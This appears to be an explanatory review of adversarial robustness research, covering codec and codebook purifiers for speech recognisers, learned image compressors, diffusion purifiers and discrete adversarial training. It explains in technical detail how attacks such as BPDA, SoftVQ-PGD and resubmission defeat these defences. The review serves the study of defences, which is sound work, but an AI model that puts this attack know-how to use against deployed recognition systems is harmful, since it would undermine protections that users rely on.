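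The group reached a similar diagnosis by tracking the loss each attack tried to increase. BPDA raised it only modestly, even at the larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised it much more. That comparison alone isn't conclusive, because SoftVQ-PGD works on a smoothed version of the codec, whose loss may be easier to increase. The word error rates through the real codec are better evidence.

In trials on 50 recordings, changing the number of noisy copies, the size of the noise or the number of steps did not alter the pattern for BPDA, so more computation of the same kind was unlikely to help. BPDA already computed eight gradients per step, or 800 per recording. SoftVQ-PGD computed 100 per recording and did more damage, so the quality of the gradients mattered more than their number.

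### Soft assignment

SoftVQ-PGD replaces each nearest-codeword choice with a weighted blend of all the codewords in that codebook. For the residual $r_k$ and codewords $e_{k,1}, e_{k,2}, \dots$, the weights and the blended output are

$$w_{k,j} = \frac{\exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,j}\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r_k - e_{k,\ell}\|_2^2/\tau)}, \qquad \tilde Q_k(r_k) = \sum_j w_{k,j}\,e_{k,j}.$$

The next stage receives the remainder, $r_k - \tilde Q_k(r_k)$. A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the nearest codeword. As $\tau$ approaches zero, that codeword gets all the weight and the formula becomes the real quantiser. The method comes from *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations* (2017), which used it to train image compressors.

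Differentiating the blend shows what the attacker gains:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde Q_k}{\partial r_k} = \frac{2}{\tau}\sum_j w_{k,j}\,(e_{k,j}-\tilde Q_k)(e_{k,j}-\tilde Q_k)^\top.$$

This is $2/\tau$ times the covariance of the codewords under their current weights, so the gradient is large only in directions that separate plausible codewords. With codewords at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, moving a vector vertically never changes its code, and the soft gradient in that direction is zero. The straight-through gradient gives vertical and horizontal moves equal weight.

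The temperature determines which vectors receive a useful gradient. At $\tau = 1$, the second codeword gets 8% of the weight for a vector at $(0.4, 0)$, and the output moves 0.61 for each unit the vector moves to the right. At $\tau = 0.1$, that slope is about 0.000000003, and only vectors close to a border, where the code is about to flip, get a useful gradient. A vector at $(0.95, 0)$, for example, has a slope of 8.4. A high temperature gives the attacker a useful gradient even far from any border, but the blended codec then differs a lot from the real one, which a low temperature approximates more accurately.

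Prescott and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature steadily from about 1.0 to 0.1 over the 100 steps. The early steps can push many vectors towards useful borders, and the later ones fit the perturbation to a close approximation of real rounding. The 2017 paper lowers the temperature for the same reason when training a network, and warns that lowering it too quickly makes the gradients vanish before the network has learned anything.

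### What happened to the best depth

SoftVQ-PGD generally did the most damage of the three attacks, with substantially higher word error rates than the other two at shallow and intermediate depths. Under this attack, the dip in error at intermediate depths largely disappeared, and error tended to fall or level off as the number of codebooks grew, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper. Prescott's group plot these results as curves, using a budget of 0.005 to compare the attacks, and state no error rates for them in the text, so the results support conclusions about the direction of the differences but not their exact size.

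A plausible reason for the change is that a perturbation made for the recogniser alone survives the codec only by luck, and coarse rounding destroys more of it. An attacker who models the codec looks for perturbations that survive the rounding, so coarse rounding protects much less but still removes speech detail. If so, the intermediate depth looked best only because the first attack was not designed to get through the codec.

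Prescott and colleagues changed their conclusion as a result. In the abstract of the first version, they said that the codecs' gains persist under adaptive attacks. In the revised abstract, they say that the apparent optimum "is not stable under adaptive evaluation" and that BPDA with EOT can overestimate robustness. SoftVQ-PGD accounts for the reversal, because the BPDA results in the revised paper still favour the codecs.

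The revision says the codecs can help against some attackers, which the classifier-only results support, but it doesn't say how much protection remains once the attacker uses the codebook. Working that out would require comparing the error rates under SoftVQ-PGD with both the 76.78% error rate that Whisper reached at the same budget with no codec and the error that each codec causes on clean speech.

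### Why the identity gradient worked so badly

As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, using the identity in BPDA assumes that the purifier's output is close to its input. A neural codec's output sounds close to its input, but the waveforms match much less well. In tests by EnCodec's designers, the version with their chosen training set-up had a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.67 decibels, so the reconstruction error had about 22% of the signal's power. For a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the error's typical amplitude would be about 0.046, or about nine times the attacker's budget of 0.005.

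An error like that can leave the speech clear. If a codec delays a 1,000-hertz tone by half a millisecond, nobody will notice, but every peak in the original now lines up with a trough in the reconstruction. BPDA computes which change to the reconstructed waveform would help fool the recogniser and applies that change to the original at the same moments, so for this tone the change would have the wrong sign.

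The codecs' training encourages such mismatches to different degrees. EnCodec's loss includes a comparison of waveforms, with a small weight. DAC's loss compares spectrograms, which record how much of each frequency is present at each moment. *Moshi* describes training Mimi without a reconstruction loss, using only a second network that scores how closely the output resembles real audio. This made objective measures of fidelity much worse, although listeners rated the sound more highly. The identity function is therefore likely to approximate Mimi particularly poorly.

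The MP3 results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. MP3 rounds the strengths of frequency components but is otherwise designed to preserve the waveform, and BPDA was far more effective against it, at least for Whisper.

The experiment doesn't isolate the quantiser's part in the failure, because the two full-pipeline attacks differ in more than their treatment of codewords. BPDA replaced the whole codec with the identity, while SoftVQ-PGD differentiated the encoder and decoder exactly. Prescott and colleagues don't report an intermediate attack that differentiates the encoder and decoder and uses the straight-through gradient only at the quantiser, as EnCodec's designers did in training. Such an attack might have done nearly as well as soft assignment, since one of this kind defeated the classifier reading TiTok's codes.

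The results therefore show that a straight-through attack can badly overstate robustness when it skips the entire purifier, but not that every straight-through attack would. They also don't count against BPDA in general, since *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* calls the identity approximation a "simplistic special case" of it.

### How strong was the stronger attack?

SoftVQ-PGD used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, but the same temperature can concentrate the weight on a few codewords in one codec and spread it over many in another. DAC scales vectors to length 1 before comparing them, so the squared distance between any two is at most 4. If the attack used these scaled vectors, then at a temperature of 1 no codeword in a 1,024-entry codebook could receive more than about 5% of the weight, even if the encoder's vector matched it exactly. The attack would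 have begun against a codec whose output was close to an average of the whole codebook. Distances in EnCodec have no such limit, so the weight may have been much more concentrated in the early steps of the attack on it.

Depth has a similar effect, because the residuals usually shrink from one stage to the next. In the example with codewords at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 reduces the second codeword's weight from 8% to almost zero. If all the distances were ten times smaller, as they might be several stages later, the same change in temperature would reduce its weight only from 49% to 44%. The deeper codebooks would still be blending their codewords at the end of the attack, whereas the real codec uses only one from each codebook.

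This could weaken the attack at large depths and explain part of the fall in error there. If so, the new advice to use more codebooks would depend on the attack as much as the old advice to use an intermediate number did. The effect may be small, because the deepest codebooks also contribute least to the sound. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that the sharpness varies and say their results are not worst-case estimates.

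Mimi's quantiser also differs from the single sequence in the formula. One codebook, trained to carry phonetic information, works in parallel with a residual sequence of the others, and the decoder receives the sum of the two outputs. The paper gives only the single-sequence formula and doesn't explain how SoftVQ-PGD handled the split. Mimi does suit the attack well in one respect, because its decoder received unquantised vectors during half of its training. Blended vectors should therefore be closer to its training inputs than to those of a decoder trained only on codewords.

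An attacker could easily improve on the fixed schedule. The 2017 paper on soft assignment adjusts the temperature using the gap between the soft and hard losses, and the same rule would adapt the schedule to each codec. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes another option, which uses the real quantiser in the forward pass and soft assignment only for the gradient. An evaluator could also keep the most damaging of the three attacks for each recording, which can only raise the measured error.

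The tests covered base-size recognisers and clean English recordings, with the perturbation added directly to the file. Larger recognisers may respond differently. Prescott and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to transcribe a particular command has to control the decoder's output much more closely than one who only wants to cause errors, so a codec may offer more protection against targeted attacks, but the untargeted results can't confirm this.

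## Learned image compression under strong attacks: the part played by the decoder

In *Keep It Real*, researchers at ETH Zürich placed image compressors in front of classifiers and attacked them in six ways, most of which went through the compressor. In most cases, the best attack on each compressor left the classifier with little accuracy. Compressors whose decoders invent realistic detail generally did better, and the researchers conclude that realism is a genuine source of robustness. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because even with the most robust compressor of those they attacked at length, the classifier lost almost half its remaining accuracy when the attack ran for 400 steps instead of 10.

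These compressors round each latent number separately instead of using a learned codebook, so the results don't show how well a codebook purifier would do. But rounding blocks gradients in the same way as a codebook lookup, and both designs use a decoder to turn the quantised latents back into an image. The findings about gradients, step counts and decoders should therefore also apply to codebook purifiers.

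### Rounding without a codebook

A learned image codec has an encoder that turns a picture into an array of numbers, a rounding step, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture. The rounding levels are typically one unit apart, so each number's margin before it rounds to a different level is at most 0.5. The levels also have no upper or lower limit, so a strong perturbation could give the decoder values far outside its training range. The decoder of a vector-quantised autoencoder can receive only codewords from its codebook.

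The bottleneck is still narrow. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports about 0.15 bits per pixel for HiFiC, one of the learned codecs, at its strongest compression. That is about 7,500 bits for a 224 by 224 pixel image, compared with 1.2 million for the raw pixels.

Designers deal with the missing gradient in different ways during training. *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (2018), which introduced the Hyperprior codec, replaces rounding with random noise in training and uses real rounding when the codec is in use. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, trained HiFiC's decoder on rounded numbers with the straight-through gradient. Iwai, Miyazaki and Omachi (2024), in *Controlling Rate, Distortion, and Realism*, did the same for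 their codec, CRDR. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) also describes straight-through training and plain rounding at test time.

*Keep It Real* is less clear about how its attacks got past the rounding step, stating only that learned codecs support gradient computation natively. It also calls them deterministic, which rules out the training noise. The attacks on HiFiC and CRDR therefore probably used exact gradients for the encoder and decoder, and the straight-through gradient only for the rounding.

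### Distortion and realism

Engineers judge a codec's reconstructions by two standards. Distortion is the average difference between an image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. Realism describes how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images:

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat x)], \qquad \mathcal{R} = -d(p_{\hat X}, p_X).$$

Here $\Delta$ compares two images, for example by squared error, and $d$ compares two probability distributions. Training minimises

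$$L = L_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\mathcal{D} - \beta\mathcal{R},$$

where $L_{\text{rate}}$ is the number of bits the description takes, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the weight of distortion and realism.

A decoder's aims of low squared error and realistic texture conflict. Suppose the codes for a patch of grass leave open whether a pixel is dark (0) or light (1), with equal chances. A decoder trained only for low squared error outputs 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and turns the grass into a grey blur. A realistic decoder outputs 0 or 1. It gets half of these pixels wrong, so its average error is 0.5, but the result looks like grass. HiFiC learns to generate such texture using a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals.

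Two of the codecs let the user choose how realistic the decoded image looks. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (2022) describes MRIC, whose decoder can turn a single compressed description into a smooth picture or a detailed one. CRDR's decoder also receives the realism setting $\beta$ as an input, but its encoder does not. At a given quality level, the low-realism and high-realism versions of CRDR therefore produce identical codes for the same image, so any difference in how they respond to that image comes from the decoder. Comparing these versions tests the decoder's role better than comparing two separately trained codecs would.

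### Six attacks

The group used ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, and two standard classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. All six attacks used PGD with an L-infinity budget.

| Attack | Loss to increase | Gradient used for the codec | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only | Classifier's error | None, codec left out | 10 |
| True-gradient | Error of codec and classifier together | The codec's own | 10 |
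| Straight-through | Error of codec and classifier together | Identity for the whole codec | 10 |
| U-Net | Error of codec and classifier together | A network trained to imitate the codec | 100 |
| Reconstruction | Squared difference between image and reconstruction | The codec's own | 20 |
| Borrowed realism | Error of codec and classifier together | The same codec at another realism setting | 10 |

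The U-Net attack is BPDA with a small U-Net standing in for the compressor. The group trained the U-Net on pairs of images before and after compression, including images with added noise. Soft assignment serves a similar purpose for a codebook, but an attacker can train the U-Net from the purifier's inputs and outputs alone, without knowing how the purifier works inside.

With ResNet50 and a budget of 4/255, accuracy was as follows. "Low" and "high" refer to realism.

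| Codec | No attack | Classifier-only | Reconstruction | Straight-through | U-Net | True-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.82% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.84% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 68.67% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 8.72% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 54.48% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 16.43% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 59.20% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 11.83% |
| CRDR, low | 46.02% | 44.92% | 41.28% | 39.36% | 28.96% | 16.30% |
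| CRDR, high | 61.72% | 59.80% | 55.67% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 35.88% |

Most of these codecs are excellent defences against the classifier-only attack. With HiFiC, accuracy fell by two points under that attack but by almost fifty under the true-gradient attack. The published results for VQUNet and the radio purifier come only from the easier kind of test.

The straight-through attack worked well against Hyperprior and JPEG, which had the highest clean accuracy and so probably changed the images least, but poorly against the rest. BPDA had failed on speech codecs in much the same way. If the true-gradient attack on HiFiC used a straight-through gradient at the rounding step, that crude approximation was good enough, and the straight-through attack failed because it skipped the encoder and decoder.

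Attacking the reconstruction did little to weaken any codec as a defence. A perturbation can make a reconstruction much less accurate without making it look like a different object, and this attack does not use the classifier.

### The codec that hid its gradient

Hyperprior is the clearest case of gradient masking in these experiments. Accuracy was 78.84% under PGD with the codec's own gradient, slightly higher than with no attack. It was 48.76% when the attack ignored the codec and 0.98% under the U-Net attack. The true-gradient attack must have been faulty, because it did less damage than the attack that ignored the codec.

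To confirm this, the group replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector and ran 400 steps on 5,000 images. Accuracy at 4/255 was 79.22% with the random vector, 78.92% with the supposed gradient and 79.20% without an attack, so the gradient helped the attacker no more than noise did.

The paper doesn't identify the cause, but it is probably rounding. Hyperprior was trained with noise, so its test-time rounding may have no straight-through gradient. PGD would then never leave its random starting point, and the classifier would receive an image with a little random noise, which hardly affects it. The reconstruction attack on Hyperprior probably failed for the same reason, since it relies on the same gradient. Under those two attacks alone, Hyperprior appears to be the most robust codec in the table, but it is the least robust when each codec is judged by the attack that damages it most.

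Masking also explains why Räber and colleagues' earlier paper reported that compressing and decompressing an image several times in a row made the defence much stronger. In *Keep It Real*, 50 rounds of JPEG kept accuracy at 67.92% at a budget of 8/255 when PGD used gradients through all 50. When the attacker used gradients through a single round instead, accuracy fell to 7.10%, barely above the 5.50% for a defence with only one round. Gradients through many rounds were nearly useless to the attacker. Perturbations computed through 25 rounds lowered the accuracy of a classifier without JPEG only from 80.64% to 78.94%.

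### What realism adds, and how long it lasts

High realism looks very effective against ten-step PGD. CRDR kept 35.88% accuracy with it and 16.30% without. MRIC, which the group tested only with ten-step PGD and its borrowed-realism variant, kept 39.00% with high realism and 26.68% without. The vision transformer was easier to fool, but high realism helped CRDR there too, with 28.28% accuracy against 14.44%.

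Ten steps is a short attack, however. The group also ran longer ones on 5,000 images, using CRDR's own gradients and ResNet50.

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
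| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

High realism gives higher accuracy in every row, and the decoder probably explains the difference because the two versions share an encoder and a rounding step. But much of the lead exists before any attack. High realism raises clean accuracy by 15.9 points, presumably because the classifier handles sharp pictures better than blurred ones. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, the lead is 11.5 points. Realism still helps in relative terms, since the high-realism version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version keeps 17%.

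Comparisons between codecs are less favourable to realism. ELIC, which has no realism training, kept 16.43% under its most damaging attack at 4/255, compared with 11.83% for HiFiC. The low-realism version of MRIC also beat HiFiC. Realism is therefore one influence among several, and comparing codecs that also differ in architecture and bitrate can't isolate its effect.

*Keep It Real* offers two reasons why realism might help. Realistic reconstructions stay close to the images the classifier was trained on, and the texture that the decoder invents may mask the remaining perturbation. The second reason is weaker than it seems when the decoder is deterministic, because the invented texture depends on the codes, the codes depend on the input, and an attacker can differentiate through the whole chain. *Keep It Real* reports that attacks on the high-realism version could alter the generated texture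 while the images still looked realistic.

### Is the robustness inherent?

The abstract says the robustness "is not due to gradient masking" and suggests that realism confers "inherent robustness". One argument against masking is that CRDR's accuracy falls almost to zero at a budget of 16/255 (1.30% after 400 steps), so its gradients must carry information, unlike Hyperprior's. This rules out complete masking, but it doesn't show that the attack finds the harmful perturbations that exist within 4/255, where there is less room for error and a rough gradient hinders the attacker more.

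The group also plotted the loss around attacked images and measured its standard deviation, which was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR, so realism evidently didn't make the loss surface rougher. But both versions of CRDR made it about six times as rough as it was for the classifier alone, which is a reason to expect PGD to struggle with either. According to the appendix, CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking" that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome.

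The borrowed-realism attack shows a similar but small effect. At 8/255, attacking high-realism CRDR left 24.32% accuracy with its own gradient and 21.18% with the gradient of a less realistic setting. Against low-realism CRDR, its own gradient worked best. A realistic decoder may therefore give attackers slightly less useful gradients than a smoother one, although running more attack steps made a much larger difference.

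Step counts also complicate one of the group's findings about masking. At 16/255, the U-Net attack left high-realism CRDR with 7.98% and the true-gradient attack left it with 13.93%. The group attributes this difference to true gradients becoming less reliable under large perturbations, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the true-gradient attack for 10. With 100 steps, the true-gradient attack left only 2.54% on the 5,000-image subset, so the codec's own gradient was probably the better one for the attack.

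At 4/255 the decline had nearly stopped by 400 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably achieve little. Smaller steps, several starting points or another loss function could still lower the 19.22% further. The default step length was a quarter of the budget, which is coarse for a long search, and the group didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

Realism alone can't guarantee the right label, although the paper suggests that perfect realism, with reconstructions indistinguishable from natural images, would be an ideal defence. The definition of realism concerns only the reconstructions as a group, and doesn't require any of them to show the same thing as its input. A perfectly realistic decoder could turn a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat, and the classifier would then give the wrong label. Defense-GAN had the same weakness, since its generator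 could produce images that fooled the classifier. Keeping the label right depends on which details survive in the codes, so a defence needs low distortion of the features that determine the label as well as realism.

Codebook models with decoders trained for realism, such as VQGAN, might benefit similarly from that training. A comparison like the one with CRDR, changing only the decoder and keeping the codebook fixed, would show how much.

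### What the codec costs

High-realism CRDR lowers ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary images from 80.64% to 62.02%, a drop of about 19 points. With this purifier, accuracy under the 400-step attack at 4/255 is about 19%.

Adversarial training appears to be the better choice. *Keep It Real* cites an adversarially trained classifier with 62.42% clean accuracy, almost the same as CRDR's, and 33.20% accuracy under a ten-step attack at 4/255. CRDR's accuracy was slightly higher after ten steps. A longer attack might also reduce the trained classifier's accuracy, but that classifier has no rounding step or extra decoder to make its gradients less smooth.

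The group also placed CRDR, at a high quality setting, in front of the 11 leading ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. All 11 lost accuracy, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and by 3.9 to 6.0 points under attack at 4/255. The best model's accuracy under attack dropped from 70.66% to 66.76%. If the codec removed perturbations in a way that helped any classifier, it should have improved accuracy under attack at least slightly. The group suggests that compression may discard the features these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers have adapted too closely to uncompressed images and PGD noise. The larger drop under attack would also be expected if the codec gave the attacker another network to exploit.

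### Diffusion purifiers

The best-known realistic purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The purifier first mixes the input with random noise $\xi$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\xi,$$

where a smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps. The noise should bury the perturbation, and the model should restore a natural image. There is no codebook or rounding, but the hope that a decoder will return every input to the set of natural images is the same.

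Diffusion purifiers have been difficult to test because their gradients pass through dozens of network calls and take a lot of memory. For this reason, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. The influential purifier DiffPure used an approximation of the full gradients. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work found that method flawed, but the attacks that replaced it either still approximated the gradient or used too few steps or random draws. When *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, DiffPure and a related purifier, GDMP, did worse than their designers had claimed.

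In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors even in the software meant to compute exact gradients. In some programs, for example, rounding could make the backward pass call the model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. An attack with corrected gradients and only ten steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05%, from a previously reported 62.11%.

They also argue that an attacker with correct gradients for the full system can steer the diffusion model's own denoising, so that it generates an image the classifier gets wrong. Designers had assumed that a perturbation must get past the diffusion model to reach the classifier. The paper's theorem describes the attacker as optimising the model's weights. The weights stay fixed and only the input changes, but the network that makes the output realistic is still open to attack.

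The other weakness is that diffusion purifiers are random, and most evaluations purified the final adversarial image only once, while an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already raised this problem in *DiffHammer*. If each purification has a 10% chance of ending in a wrong label, ten attempts produce at least one error 65% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. The defender can purify the image several times and take a majority vote, which in this example would almost never be wrong.

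Kassis and colleagues measured both cases with AutoAttack, on 256 images per dataset. They used a budget of 8/255 and 10 purified copies per image for CIFAR-10, and a budget of 4/255 and 8 copies for ImageNet.

| Data and purifier | Clean, one error counts | Attacked, one error counts | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.06% | 17.19% | 91.02% | 39.45% |
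| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 91.80% | 7.03% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 74.22% | 12.11% | 77.02% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 69.14% | 20.70% | 75.00% | 32.83% |

BPDA would have given a very different impression, since it left DiffPure with 72.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under majority vote. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, is an even starker example of how a missing gradient can hide a purifier's weakness. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, and standard software ignores the gradient of that guidance by default. Its reported accuracy of about 92% on CIFAR-10 fell to between 2.7% and 4.3% when the attack included the missing gradient and any error among 128 purifications counted as a failure of the defence.

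Kassis and colleagues defeated the majority vote with a different kind of perturbation. They optimised smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise has more trouble masking. Accuracy under majority vote fell to 3.13% or less for every combination of purifier and classifier they tried. This attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest pixel change, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

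These results weaken the comparison in *Keep It Real*, which calls CRDR comparable in robustness to diffusion purifiers because it kept 35.88% accuracy at 4/255, while two diffusion purifiers had kept 38.71% and 42.15%. All three figures come from attacks that later proved too weak. Under stronger attacks, CRDR keeps 19.22%. DiffPure on ImageNet keeps between 12% and 21%, depending on the classifier, if a single error across repeated submissions counts as a failure, or about 30% to 33% with a majority vote. Resubmitting an image to CRDR doesn't help an attacker, because the codec returns the same output each time. CRDR and DiffPure therefore look similar against an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image, though the classifiers and test images differed, and DiffPure reduces clean accuracy much less.

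CRDR's main advantage is speed. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the diffusion purifier that the Zürich group timed took more than an hour. Attacking a cut-down version of that purifier on 64 images took the group two days on two high-end graphics processors. Attacks on CRDR were fast enough to run for 400 steps on 5,000 images, so its weaknesses are better documented. VQUNet and the radio purifier also need only one pass through an autoencoder, so attacks of that length should be practical for them too.

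## Codebooks used in training: discrete tokens, discrete adversarial examples and poisoned data

Most of the codebooks described so far filter the inputs of a finished classifier. A codebook can also shape what the classifier learns. In four experiments, researchers used a codebook to supply part of the classifier's input, to make harder training images or to clean training data that someone had tampered with. They reported gains in all four. The clearest gains were in recognising unusual images and in stopping attackers who had to act before the defender's codebook existed, but these results give little evidence of how well the classifier would resist an attacker who can study the finished system.

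### VQGAN

Three of the four experiments use VQGAN, a vector-quantised autoencoder that Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced in 2021. Like the image codec HiFiC, it avoids blurred output by training against a discriminator $D$, a second network that learns to tell real images $x$ from reconstructions $\hat x$. One version of the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda L_{\text{GAN}}, \qquad L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat x))],$$

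where $L_{\text{VQ}}$ contains the usual codebook and commitment losses. The discriminator tries to raise $L_{\text{GAN}}$ and the autoencoder tries to lower it, which pushes the decoder towards realistic detail. The quantiser still picks the nearest codeword, so an attacker flips its codes in the same way as before.

### Codewords as part of the input

A vision transformer is a classifier that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and combines information from all of them. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Chengzhi Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also gave the transformer a codeword for each patch. They trained a VQGAN, then froze its encoder, which assigns each 16-by-16-pixel patch one of 1,024 codewords. The transformer receives the codeword's vector joined to a short vector computed from the raw pixels. Because a codeword describes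 its patch only roughly, they expected the transformer to rely more on how the patches fit together.

They trained on ImageNet and tested on ordinary photographs and on several collections of unusual images. These are the results for the base-size transformer.

| Test images | Pixels only | Codewords only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73% | 78.67% | 79.48% |
| Cartoons, paintings and other renditions | 38.15% | 48.82% | 44.77% |
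| Sketches | 28.60% | 39.10% | 34.59% |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | 10.39% | 22.19% | 19.38% |
| Unaltered photographs chosen to be hard | 16.92% | 14.77% | 17.20% |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 53.51 | 55.21 | 46.22 |

Codewords helped most on images that keep an object's shape but change its texture. Two further tests support the explanation about patches fitting together. Removing information about each patch's position lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 2 points for the ordinary transformer but by 23 points for the one with codewords. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, codewords raised the share of decisions that followed the shape from 42% to 62%, compared with 96% for people.

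Quantisation seems to matter, because the gains disappeared when continuous features from a conventional image network replaced the codewords. The closest control would be the VQGAN encoder's output before quantisation.

The corruption score is more informative about small perturbations because it averages the error over 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. With codewords alone, the base-size transformer and the next size down did slightly worse on corrupted images than with pixels alone, although the group argues that discrete tokens "are invariant under small perturbations". The smallest transformer did better with codewords alone. At both of the larger sizes, combining codewords with pixels gave a lower error than pixels alone.

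Codewords also lose information that a classifier may need. The reconstructions failed on text, human faces, parallel lines and small objects, and one lost the whales in a photograph because they were too small. The pixel vector makes up for some of this loss, but it also lets a perturbation bypass the codebook, as the unquantised skip connections do in the segmentation network.

None of these test sets contains adversarial images. Xiaofeng Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested on such images while evaluating their own training method in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*. Under FGSM, they measured 45.76% accuracy for the transformer with codewords and 44.32% for a similar one without them. On DamageNet, a fixed set of adversarial images made against other classifiers, accuracy was 44.91% with codewords and 45.24% without. The codewords therefore made almost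 no difference on adversarial images, although they had nearly doubled accuracy on repainted photographs.

Even the FGSM figure may overstate robustness. The published training code blocks gradients at the VQGAN encoder, so an FGSM attack run on that code unchanged would choose its perturbation only for its effect on the pixel vectors. Attacks that pass gradients through the codes can be very effective. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the straight-through gradient to attack a classifier that reads the UniTok tokenizer's codes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.3% to zero at a budget of 2/255.

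### Training on discrete adversarial examples

Xiaofeng Mao's group used VQGAN to make training images. Ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, but it can raise accuracy on clean inputs in language tasks, where inputs consist of discrete words. The group wanted the same benefit for images and treated codewords as a kind of visual vocabulary.

Write $Q$ for the whole VQGAN, from image to reconstruction. The training objective is

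$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L(Q(x+\delta), y, \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following, with the weights of $Q$ fixed throughout:

1. Reconstruct the image, $\hat x = Q(x)$.
2. Compute the perturbation $\delta = \alpha \nabla_{\hat x} L(\hat x, y, \theta)$, with $\alpha = 0.1$.
3. Add it to the original image and reconstruct the result, $x_{\text{adv}} = Q(x + \delta)$.
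4. Update the classifier to label $x_{\text{adv}}$ correctly.

In the second step, the group treated the entire VQGAN as the identity in the backward pass. A straight-through gradient at the quantiser alone would have been enough, but backpropagating through the encoder and decoder would have more than tripled the memory and computation. Treating the VQGAN as the identity is the simplest form of BPDA, so every training step contains a one-step full-pipeline attack on a purified classifier.

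They then removed the VQGAN at test time, which left an ordinary classifier with ordinary gradients.

| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | DamageNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.13% | 12.19% | 5.94% | 76.70 |
| ResNet50, discrete adversarial training | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% | 74.16 |
| Vision transformer | 79.91% | 44.32% | 45.24% | 54.50 |
| Vision transformer, discrete adversarial training | 81.46% | 51.82% | 45.70% | 44.65 |

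Clean accuracy rose for both classifiers, which is rare for adversarial training. The method also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, though the perturbations tested were at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual size in the experiments on image codecs.

It is a weaker defence than some other methods. AdvProp, an earlier method that trains on ordinary adversarial images, gave the same transformer 72.38% accuracy under FGSM and 79.54% on clean images. The group also compared its ResNet50 with conventionally adversarially trained ones, and the best of those trained for a budget of 4/255 had only 63.86% clean accuracy. But that comparison covers clean, corrupted and unusual images and leaves out attacks, which conventional adversarial training is designed to resist.

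### Where the gain came from

The group also trained ResNet50 on reconstructions without any perturbation, and on reconstructions in which it had replaced codewords at random.

| Training images | Codes changed | No attack | FGSM | DamageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | none | 76.13% | 12.19% | 5.94% |
| Plain reconstructions | none | 76.38% | 23.94% | 9.12% |
| Random codewords replaced | 3.8% | 76.47% | 29.01% | 10.70% |
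| Adversarial, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.8% | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% |
| Adversarial, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13% | 74.28% | 36.20% | 17.76% |

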